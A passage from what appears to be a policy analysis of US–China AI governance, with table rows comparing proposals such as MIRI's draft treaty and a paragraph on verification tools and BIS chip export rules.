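| Goldstein and Salib | Some speed, and the use of throttling | Some speed | The same | It ends, or never starts, if China agrees |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Frontier training, and secrecy about chips | The same | Chip factories, all but the smallest clusters, and research | It applies only to countries outside the treaty |

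The options that would slow AI development most also need the most checking, and inspectors don't yet have all the tools to do it. The two governments could start with the options in the first two rows of the table while engineers build those tools. To agree on the options further down, Washington would have to decide what it wants in exchange for chips. BIS's current rules don't specify any limit on AI development that China could accept in exchange for having the rules lifted.
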